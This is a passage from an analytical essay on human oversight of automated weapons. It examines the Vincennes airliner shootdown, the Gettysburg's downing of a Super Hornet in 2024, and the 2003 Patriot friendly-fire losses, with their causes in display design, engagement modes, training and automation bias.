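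Fogarty considered whether two aircraft had been confused on the data link and ruled it out, but he was asking whether they had shared the number 4131, which is not what Rogers claimed. The U.S. Naval Institute rightly objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the airliner reached 20 miles, so a mistake at that point could not have led to his original decision. The mistake could still have affected whether he fired, because he then held fire for more than a minute and could have changed his mind.

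The timing of the reports is a bigger problem. Track 4474 left the Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator called it up. Even if he did so in the last second of 10:22, the track was gone by about 10:23:40. According to Fogarty, the altitudes passed to Rogers over the circuit were correct until 10:23:45, and the coordinator began to report a descent only then. He is very unlikely to have been reading those altitudes from a track that had disappeared. He also gave ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles with his reports, which fit the airliner and not a jet more than 100 miles away.

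The change of number therefore explains at most one wrong answer to Rogers, when the airliner was 20 miles away. If he did get that answer, he had already heard that the aircraft was descending and had waited anyway, which weakens General Crist's view that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The main change in the next minute was the aircraft's distance.

The case against the equipment doesn't depend on the A-6, because a system that renumbers an aircraft without alerting the people watching it invites mistakes, whether or not it caused this one. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues more broadly that choices about software development contributed to four failures, including the Vincennes error. It blames a separate Patriot malfunction, in a computer left running too long without a reboot, on the distance between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it.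 Aboard the Vincennes, the identification equipment kept picking up signals from the airfield after the airliner had left, and the captain's screens did not show altitude. These mundane details are the best evidence for such a view, better than the reused number.

### The captain's choices

Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, thought the trouble began well before the airliner took off. In 1989 he criticised the Vincennes in the Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he said that other officers called the ship "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was not its strong point.

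The nickname dated from an incident on 2 June 1988. The U.S. Naval Institute's account of it draws on interviews with Carlson and the officer he was about to relieve, Captain Robert Hattan. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, as international law allowed. Rogers brought the Vincennes close and ordered the Sides to take up a position 1,500 yards behind the Iranian frigate. Hattan protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters agreed, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told Rogers to back off and watch.

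On 3 July nobody restrained Rogers for long. The Vincennes went north after a helicopter reported gunfire. The helicopter's pilot told investigators that he had flown within two or three miles of the Iranian boats, though his orders were to stay at least four miles away. Rogers later asked for permission to fire on the boats, which he described as closing on his ships, and received it at 10:11. The ship's data show the boats turning towards the Vincennes at 10:12, after it had crossed into Iranian waters.

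The public learned much of this only in July 1992, when Newsweek published "Sea of Lies" by John Barry and Roger Charles, who had worked with ABC's *Nightline*. As Roberts summarises it, the article described an overeager captain, a panicked crew and a cover-up. It accepted scenario fulfillment as the reason the crew mistakenly reported that the aircraft was descending, but blamed Rogers for putting them in that position.

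Crowe, who had retired, gave the Navy's side before the House Armed Services Committee later that month. He said that the article rested on slim evidence and that its charge of a cover-up was false. He again put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He also confirmed that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, which he had denied to reporters in 1988, but argued that the right of innocent passage allowed it to be there. The U.S. Naval Institute seems right to reply that a ship chasing gunboats is not in innocent passage, and that the airline pilot and the controllers had no way of knowing about the fight.

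Even so, Rogers's aggressiveness cannot explain why a climbing aircraft was reported as diving, only why he had so little time and attention to give the report. It also means that the useful time for a veto was at least ten minutes earlier, when officers ashore could have refused him permission to open fire. The admiral who gave permission did not know that the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters. His formal veto over the gun battle had the same weakness as Rogers's veto over the missiles, because he depended on a description from the people who wanted to shoot.

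### What the Sides saw

Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had much of the same information about the aircraft as the Vincennes, and he judged it harmless. When he heard that the Vincennes had designated it an F-14, he checked his own display, which showed it at about 3,000 feet and 350 knots. He asked whether it was emitting radar signals, and it was not. Both ships had tried to call it by radio and got no answer. He then had his missile radar pointed at it. Iranian military pilots usually turned for home when they detected that beam, but this aircraft flew on.

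None of that proved the aircraft was civilian, and Carlson still took it for an F-14. He called it "not a threat" because it was climbing, slow for an attacking fighter, and in the middle of his missiles' range. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. In the interview that the U.S. Naval Institute published, Carlson says he learned it was an airliner only after the missiles were launched, although Cox writes that he had already identified it as one.

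Some of the frigate captain's crew identified the aircraft as civilian before he did. Fogarty's timeline places their judgment at 10:21, about three minutes before the launch. An operator read the civil code and concluded that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. He and a colleague said they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain did not learn of their conclusion in time for it to matter.

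Carlson also overheard Rogers announce that he would shoot at 20 miles. Astonished, he rechecked his reasoning and wondered what he had missed. The Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team aboard. "He must know something I don't know", he thought, and he kept quiet. He later accepted some responsibility for his silence. Singer's account of people deferring to a superior machine fits Carlson better than it fits the men aboard the Vincennes. Carlson had no power to stop Rogers, but he had made an independent assessment and could have radioed it.

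The comparison also helps separate the other explanations. Carlson and his officers had heard the F-14 label and still read the altitude correctly, so the label alone was not enough to make people see a dive. But they were not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft's course would take it past the Sides and almost directly over the Vincennes. Even with a perfect reading of the display, an officer in Rogers's position would have had more reason than Carlson to fear the aircraft.

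### The Stark and the cost of waiting

Carlson's restraint was right in this case, but restraint had failed badly the year before. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an American radar aircraft reported an approaching Iraqi F-1 fighter to the frigate USS Stark, which was on patrol in the Gulf. The captain held his fire, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of his crew. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and the U.S. Department of Defense report calls the attack "erroneous".

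An order to hold fire whenever the evidence is unclear would protect airliners, but ships would be lost as a result. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy revised its rules to make clear that captains "do not have to be shot at before responding". It also warned airlines that aircraft that failed to identify themselves could be at risk.

The new rules soon seemed justified. On 18 April 1988, during a day of fighting between American and Iranian forces, the cruiser USS Wainwright fired missiles at an aircraft that kept closing and ignored repeated warnings. The missiles damaged the aircraft, an Iranian F-4. In February, two other F-4s had attacked a tanker with Maverick missiles about 30 miles from where the Vincennes later fired. Rogers could draw on these examples when an aircraft from the same airfield kept approaching and did not answer.

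Neither silence nor a closing course could distinguish the F-4 from the airliner, though. Carlson's reliance on precedent had the opposite weakness, because it would have reassured him just as much about the first F-14 to attack a ship. The steady climb and moderate speed he mentioned first could help separate an attacker from an airliner. They are not conclusive, but a real attacker would have tended to fly differently.

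### What the Navy set out to fix

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the Fogarty report in August 1988 and sent it to the Secretary of the Navy for action. He and Crowe had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room and thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe recommended putting that information on the large screens so that the captain and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays. His recommendation went beyond the specific fixes for altitude and the range gate.

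Other proposals concerned the crew. Fogarty wanted a stronger anti-air warfare coordinator and wanted the captain's adviser freed from talking on the radio. Crowe also called for stricter discipline on the voice circuits and a formal procedure for designating targets wherever airliners fly. Crist suggested that the Navy overload crews in simulated battles and measure how well they coped.

The Navy's main research response was Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme that studied how teams in combat information centres work under pressure. Its researchers developed training in which crews reviewed their own performance and practised passing on information and correcting one another. They also built an experimental display that plotted an aircraft's altitude over time and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. Such a display would have shown whether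 the airliner was climbing or descending, which nobody around Rogers checked.

These measures dealt with stress and confusing equipment. They did little about Carlson's complaint, since a better screen doesn't stop a captain from picking a fight or make an officer on another ship speak up.

### The Gettysburg, 36 years later

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea. The jet belonged to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was escorting. Both crew members ejected just before the missile struck, and rescuers pulled them from the water. The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet, but that missile deactivated before it reached the aircraft.

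The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), the cruiser's IFF system had malfunctioned, and the shift changed in the combat information center while the jets were flying back to the carrier. The new operators did not know about the fault. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although the operators should have recognized them as friendly from "multiple data points".

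The Gettysburg case is closer to Singer's story than the Vincennes was. In 1988 the computer held the right information and people described it wrongly. On the Gettysburg the system failed to identify a friendly aircraft, and its operators acted on the missing identification. But the failure was partly human. A missing IFF reply means almost nothing if the equipment that sends the query is broken, and the new operators could have discounted it if knowledge of the fault had not been lost at the shift change.

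A display that showed altitude more clearly would have helped little, because the cruiser's problem was identifying the aircraft. A more useful fix would be to show a warning beside every unidentified contact for as long as the IFF system was unreliable, so that the crew would not depend on one shift remembering to tell the next.

Stress may also have played a part. American jets had been striking the Houthis in Yemen, and the Super Hornet's crew had been looking for an attack drone. When they saw the Gettysburg launch a missile, they first assumed that she was shooting at the drone. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists many contributing problems, some of them systemic, and connects them with the strain that Red Sea deployments put on the people in combat information centers. That strain makes it plausible that the Gettysburg's crew was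 primed to see an attack, but it is not evidence that anyone misread a display as the Vincennes's coordinator apparently did.

The investigators were much harder on the captain than Fogarty had been on Rogers. Fogarty wrote that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given. According to the findings quoted by Task & Purpose, the Gettysburg captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and action at several levels could have prevented it. The setting may explain the different verdicts, since both ships held information that contradicted their captain's belief. An unidentified aircraft flying out of an Iranian military airfield during a gunfight has a fair chance of being hostile, whereas one approaching an American carrier while the carrier's own jets are returning is very likely to be one of those jets.

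The U.S. Navy's summary also blames too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. Aboard the Vincennes, Lieutenant Montford had called out that the aircraft might be commercial, but did not press the point after Rogers raised a hand. Carlson had said nothing. Whatever the Navy learned from TADMUS about correcting one another did not help enough in this later case.

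The last failure came after the shooting had started. A voice on one of the radio circuits said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain did not call off any engagement or tell anyone to hold or cease fire.

Those minutes began with the first report, so an order during them could have stopped further shots but not prevented the original decision to shoot. Rogers had less time between hearing of the airliner and turning the key, and most of what he heard in that time was wrong. The battle watch captain had more time and a much better source, because the report came from the people under fire.

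## Patriot: two shootdowns and what would have stopped them

In the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, unlike on the Vincennes, the first error came from the computer. It reported an enemy missile where there was none, and soldiers who could have stopped the shot accepted the report.

Investigators had less data than Fogarty had. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, travelled early in the war with the battalion that shot down the F-18. He reported in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders worked. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. The accounts therefore conflict on points that a recording might have settled.

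### A Tornado on its way home

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), just after the pilot began to descend, a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet, killing him and his navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

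The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles using very broad criteria, based on the many types in use around the world, and the Tornado met them once it began to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. With tighter criteria, however, the computer might fail to recognise a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret.

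The computer used a missing IFF reply as one of its criteria for a missile, so the missile symbol was already partly based on the missing reply. The crew could easily have taken that missing reply as separate confirmation of the symbol. An IFF query could not distinguish the Tornado from a missile, because a missile has no transponder and the Tornado's was not working.

The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission. If the missile unit logged only faults, the lack of an entry could mean either that the Tornado answered or that the unit never queried it.

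The battery might also have identified the aircraft through Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. However, Mode 1 would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in it, and a power failure might have disabled every mode.

The battery had little other information about the aircraft around it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), points out that this left the crew with no other way to identify friendly aircraft when Mode 4 failed.

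U.S. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but also listed the broad criteria, the crew's training and the battery's isolation as contributory factors. The British explanation is better because silent transponders were not unusual. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises. Planners should have expected some friendly aircraft to return without a working IFF.

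### One minute or ten seconds

The Ministry of Defence reported that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put the time at less than ten seconds. A minute would perhaps have let the crew ask the neighbouring battery whether a friendly aircraft was due, but ten seconds would have left time for little except another look at the screen.

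Both figures come from people with good access to the evidence. The British board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, and Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries. Neither source defines the start or end of the period it measured. The crew may have had a minute available and used ten seconds of it. That would fit the board's finding that they had been trained to react quickly and engage early.

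Hawley's wording doesn't quite support this reading, because he was describing how little time Patriot crews get. He was also writing about ballistic missiles at that point, whereas the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so he may have applied a figure for a different kind of target. The board's figure of a minute is the better estimate of the time available, because the board was examining this one engagement and drew a specific conclusion about waiting.

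The conclusion was that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. In the first seconds, the crew's veto was ineffective because a real missile would have produced the same symbol and the same silence, and they would have fired at it too. Waiting could have made the veto effective without new equipment, since a missile would have kept coming at them while the Tornado carried on towards its runway.

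It is unclear from the accounts which engagement mode the system was in, and so what the crew would have had to do to delay firing. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that the system would not have fired without them. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the crew would have had to stop the launch to gain time.

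Several people could have prevented the loss before the crew saw anything. *Machine Failing* traces accidents like this one to software design decisions made decades earlier. A search that goes so far back has no obvious end, so it is more useful to find the first people who had both the information and the power to prevent the accident. For the Tornado, those were the people who set Patriot's missile criteria for the war. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, and the people setting the criteria could have used Iraq's known missiles to write a tighter description. A tighter description would probably have excluded a descending Tornado, but this is not certain because the Ministry of Defence did not publish the criteria.

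The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that a control authority query every aircraft after take-off and get a positive reply. This check would have alerted the Tornado's crew if their IFF had already failed. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, although the board found the instructions to aircrew misleading.

### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before a Patriot fired. To allow this, according to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but stayed in automatic mode.

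Early on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F-18s near Karbala, on the way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Patriot battalion in the area was expecting missiles with chemical warheads there. An order from the battalion's command post then set off a launch:

1. The batteries are in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. If everyone does nothing, nothing fires.
2. The computer reports a ballistic missile. Only the standby setting now prevents a launch.
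3. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command post, orders, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wants to be prepared in case he decides to fire.
4. The batteries obey. The computer now has a threat and a usable launcher, and it fires without asking for approval.
5. The only veto left is to abort the interceptor in flight. Someone has to realise within seconds that it has gone and that its target is a mistake.

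Until he gave the order, the director could veto a launch by withholding consent, but afterward the system would fire unless someone stopped it. Because the order sounded like preparation, he believed he had yet to decide whether to fire and saw no reason to hurry.

The commanders had also given up much of the speed of automatic mode by keeping the launchers on standby, since nothing could fire until a person gave an order. This delay did not give the battalion the benefit of human consent, because the man who gave the order did not know he was consenting to a launch.

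Commanders could have avoided this by switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode when they put the launchers on standby. The order "ready" would then only have readied the launchers, though crews would have needed another step to fire at a real missile. A simpler remedy was to keep the settings and change the order for raising the launchers from "ready" to "fire". This would have taken no longer to say, and the director would have known that he was deciding whether to fire.

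Riggs, citing unnamed sources, gives a similar account of the order. In his version, an officer at the command post told Echo Battery to bring its launchers up to operate, which "cocked the gun". An automated sequence then launched two missiles. A soldier could have pressed a tab on the console to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. The radar screens showed that the target was destroyed, and the crews celebrated. Even after the aircraft came down, nothing on the display indicated the mistake.

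### Three accounts of one track

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of its own investigation, released in December 2004. A Patriot battery mistook the F-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also detected the jet, and its operators decided that the supposed missile was aimed at them and the unit they were defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command post then ordered two missiles launched.

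Central Command's version says the director decided to fire, whereas Hawley says he only meant to prepare. The difference may be only in wording. The order to bring up the launchers did launch the missiles, so a short summary might well describe it as a decision to fire. Hawley's account is more convincing because he explains how the order worked, and because Riggs's sources described the same thing years earlier.

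If the director chose to fire because two batteries agreed, he weighed the evidence badly, and better evidence might have helped. If he only meant to get ready, he had not finished weighing the evidence, and better evidence might have arrived too late. The Army board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command said that operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that there was a false track with no object behind it, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none, and found White's F-18 instead. But ten years earlier Hawley had written that the system misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile, which agrees with Central Command.

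Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed an explanation that could reconcile the two versions. He suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that the false missile was a kind of radar ghost produced by a real aircraft.

A radar sends out a pulse, times the echo and works out the distance from the delay. If the echo takes a time *t* to return, the object is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Suppose that a second, similar radar is lighting up the same aircraft. Its pulse also bounces off the aircraft and may reach the first radar slightly after the first radar's own echo. The first radar then treats the late arrival as an echo from something further away. If the second pulse arrives later by Δ*t*, the ghost appears beyond the aircraft by

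*c*Δ*t*/2.

Postol's example uses a delay of a tenth of a millisecond, which puts the ghost 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. The radar beam points upwards, so the ghost also appears higher. If the aircraft is 30 kilometres away at 30,000 feet, the ghost is 45 kilometres away at about 45,000 feet. Postol argues that for some aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

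If this happened on 2 April, Hawley was right that there was no missile at the reported position, and Central Command was right that the aircraft had caused the report. It would also be less of a coincidence that the interceptor found an F-18 nearby. Postol called his explanation a guess and had no recordings from that night to test it against. Hawley's later mention of interference fits his explanation but does not confirm it.

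### Why two radars can make the same mistake

A second radar's report is useful only if that radar would probably not repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose a Patriot radar mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile and almost never misses a real missile. If two such radars make their mistakes independently, the second report is about 1,000 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft, so it should multiply the odds of a real missile by about 1,000. But if whatever misled the first radar also misleads the second nine times out of ten, the second report is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely for a real missile, and it should barely raise the operators' confidence.

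The two batteries' mistakes could have been correlated for several reasons. They used the same type of radar and similar software, so an aircraft whose path matched one battery's criteria for a missile might well have matched the other's. Newdick (2026), in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*, also notes that both batteries were reportedly defending the same Army division. Radars that close together may illuminate the same aircraft. If Postol's explanation is correct, the second radar could have helped cause the first one's mistake, and adding more radars would have produced more ghosts.

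The operators' reports were not independent either. According to Riggs's sources, the symbol on Echo Battery's screen indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. The command post also confirmed the track. A soldier at Echo might have counted the symbol, the other batteries and the command post as three sources, though all three may have been based on the same false radar returns.

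Comparing where two radars placed a target might have been a better check, unless the radars were close together. Both should place a real missile at the same point in the sky, but two ghosts of one aircraft would usually appear at different points, because each lies along the line from its own radar through the aircraft. Such a comparison was not dependable in practice, because American air-defence systems lacked the communication links and the ability to match one another's tracks, as the Defense Science Board found.

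It is less clear whether the speed reading would have saved White. If the computer was tracking the aircraft itself, as Central Command concluded, the reading should have been far too low for a ballistic missile. If it was tracking a ghost of the kind Postol describes, the speed might also have looked right for a missile.

### The battery that waited

White's flight leader was still in the air when the system also classified his F-18 as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, received orders to launch. Its officers delayed firing to look more closely at the flight data, and the aircraft survived.

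Alpha came closest in this case to an effective veto. Its officers had reason to wait because Alpha was further to the rear and had more time, while Echo's crew believed a missile was about to land on them. The same soldiers might have acted differently had they swapped places, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of time than for the judgment of either crew.

By then everyone in the battalion had reason to doubt what the screens showed. Riggs had seen false missiles on them in Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

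A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army did not tell the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. An internal Army briefing later concluded that sharing the experience could have reduced the problem. That was probably true for units that had never seen false tracks, but Echo's battalion had seen them and still could not tell them from real ones. The sources also said that the track on 2 April looked highly credible and resembled none of the false ones the crew had seen.

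The warning would have been more useful to pilots. White's father complained that nobody had told aircrews that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. White knew about the Tornado shootdown and emailed his mother about avoiding the Patriot batteries, but he did not know that his own aircraft could appear on their screens as a missile.

White would have had the best chance of surviving if the commanders who introduced the standby arrangement after the Tornado's loss had also taken the batteries out of automatic mode. After the order to make the launchers ready, the director would then still have had to decide whether to fire, with time to check the track's speed or notice that it had vanished. If he was as confident as Central Command suggests, he might have approved the shot anyway. Commanders banned fully automatic launcher settings after White's death, according to Trench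 Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

The next day, according to Riggs, Echo's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers did nothing because they did not trust the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The officers also had another reason for doubt, because fifteen missiles at once would have been an extraordinary attack by Iraq's standards, and Patriot engaged only nine in the whole war. But a crew that has stopped believing its radar may also ignore a real missile, and nobody knows what Echo would have done if the radar had displayed just one.

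### An F-16 fires on a Patriot

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The day before, a Patriot crew had killed two British airmen after mistaking their aircraft for an incoming anti-radiation missile.

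The pilot had full control of his weapon but ambiguous evidence about his target. A radar had locked on to him, and the lock could have come from either side. The Defense Science Board accepted that he believed he was attacking an enemy missile battery. Trench Art quotes another F-16 pilot who was glad of the result: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." The remark shows how pilots had come to feel about Patriot, but it isn't evidence of what this pilot knew when he fired.

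It is also uncertain who was watching the Patriot's screens. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. Neither Central Command nor the Defense Science Board mentioned this. If it is true, nobody could have noticed the F-16 or vetoed a launch. Since the battery did not fire, either the computer had not classified the F-16 as a threat or the launchers were not ready.

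The three friendly-fire cases involving Patriot had different causes. A transponder failed in the Tornado, the fatal step in the F-18's case was an order to get ready, and the F-16's pilot mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one. Soon after the F-18's loss, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* argued that something as simple as a broken transponder was unlikely to be the cause, because there had been three separate cases. This argument assumed that all three had the same cause.

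The planners at the Combined Air Operations Centre in Saudi Arabia were probably the first people who could have prevented the F-16's attack. According to the Ministry of Defence, the centre coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. It could have told pilots where the Patriot batteries were, or ordered them to check with a radar aircraft before attacking any radar in those areas. Other pilots did call the radar aircraft when a Patriot locked on to them, and asked for the lock to be broken. But a pilot may not have time to call if an enemy missile is already on its way, and the controllers might not have known where a fast-moving Army battery had stopped that day. Still, a Patriot had shot down a friendly aircraft the day before, so the centre had good reason to expect trouble between pilots and batteries.

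The attack on the radar also gives a rough idea of what the crew that shot down the Tornado would have risked by waiting. A real anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery and hurt nobody, though the crew may have been sheltering at the time and another missile could have done worse. A battery that loses its radar also cannot protect the troops behind it from ballistic missiles. Waiting for part of a minute would have put the crew, the radar and those troops at risk if the symbol was right, but would probably have saved two lives if it was wrong.

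## How Patriot crews were taught to trust the system

In both Patriot shootdowns the crews did roughly what the Army had trained them to do. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, wanted to know how that training had come about. He had noticed what he called an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. In an email that Hawley quotes, he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

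Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory, where John Hawley worked, for help. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. The inquiries had already gone through each shootdown step by step, so the team looked at decisions made over the preceding 25 years.

### A setting from nuclear missile defence

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. After someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer ran most of the battle by itself.

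This was reasonable for Safeguard, which was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost anything arriving there on a ballistic path during such an attack would be part of it. A wasted interceptor would also matter far less than a warhead that got through. A human check would have taken time and caught few mistakes.

Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. The computer can misclassify a descending fighter as a missile, and a mistaken shot kills the people aboard. Hawley's early studies for the Army suggested that Patriot's logic was too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. In automatic mode, operators also had few points at which they could influence the computer's decisions.

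When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. It had kept the mode because the software already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergency. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic. Hawley heard stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, although Theodore Postol and other critics argued that Patriot had missed most of the Scuds.

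By 2002 automatic engagement had become the default, according to an Army manual cited in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The manual's reason was that a ballistic missile leaves the operator very little time to decide. That is true of real ballistic missiles, but the computer decided which tracks to classify as missiles. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Friendly aircraft were therefore in danger mainly when the computer mistook them for missiles, a mistake that crews did not expect.

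### The work left to the crew

Hawley's explanation of the shootdowns starts with what he calls "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew. They paid little attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

The operators' most important remaining task was to catch the computer's mistakes. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and the Army assumed that operators would compensate. Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption. Developers kept looking for a technical fix, but later software did not fully correct the fault. Crew training and operating procedures did not reflect the test results, so crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, and even alert operators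 had no reason to look for that error.

Training made this worse. The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and set up a battery, as a routine to master. Crews that performed the routine well thought they were ready for combat, and their commanders agreed. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Soldiers drilled this way practise responding to a missile symbol without questioning whether it is correct.

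The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion's command post, the two places from which someone could stop a shot. After 1991 it had reduced its crews' experience levels and the amount of training they received. Hawley sums up the resulting culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". This culture led to automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on what the computer reported.

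Hawley worked backwards from two accidents to reach this explanation, and he had no differently trained crews for comparison. The officers of Alpha Battery, in the same battalion as those who shot down the F-18, delayed firing at a second F-18 long enough to save it. They had more time than the first crew, but their restraint shows that the culture made a bad shot more likely but not certain.

Too much trust is a good explanation of why a crew would fire at the Tornado based on a symbol, but it fits the F-18 case less well. If Hawley is right about that case, the tactical director did not mean to fire yet and had forgotten, or never known, what his order would do in automatic mode. That looks more like inexperience and poor training than trust.

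### The warning of 1992

Hawley had expected something like this. In 1992 he was working on automated command and control for the air-defence community at Fort Bliss, and the research he read convinced him that the Army was heading for trouble with the automatic mode. He recalls that he raised his concerns with the people who developed the system and its training and "got nowhere". He then wrote a paper to focus the discussion.

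The Army Research Laboratory published a version of that paper, by Hawley and colleagues, in March 2005. Its main points concern what happens to people who supervise a machine that usually works:

- They cannot stay vigilant for long when nothing out of the ordinary happens.
- A long run of successes leads them to skip checks they would otherwise make.
- They lose practice at doing the task by hand, so they are slower to notice a fault and slower to take over.
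- They often need more training than operators of a manual system, because they have to understand how the computer reaches its decisions.

The Army had acted on the opposite belief about training. A warrant officer from the Army's inquiry later told Hawley that the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the Iraq war.

Most of the evidence that Hawley foresaw the problem comes from Hawley himself, and the published paper appeared after the shootdowns. But he was certainly working on the subject long before then, since the Army published his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* in June 1994. He warned about kinds of error, but he concedes that specialists like him are very weak at predicting when errors will happen or how many there will be, so the Army could not have learned from him how large the risk was.

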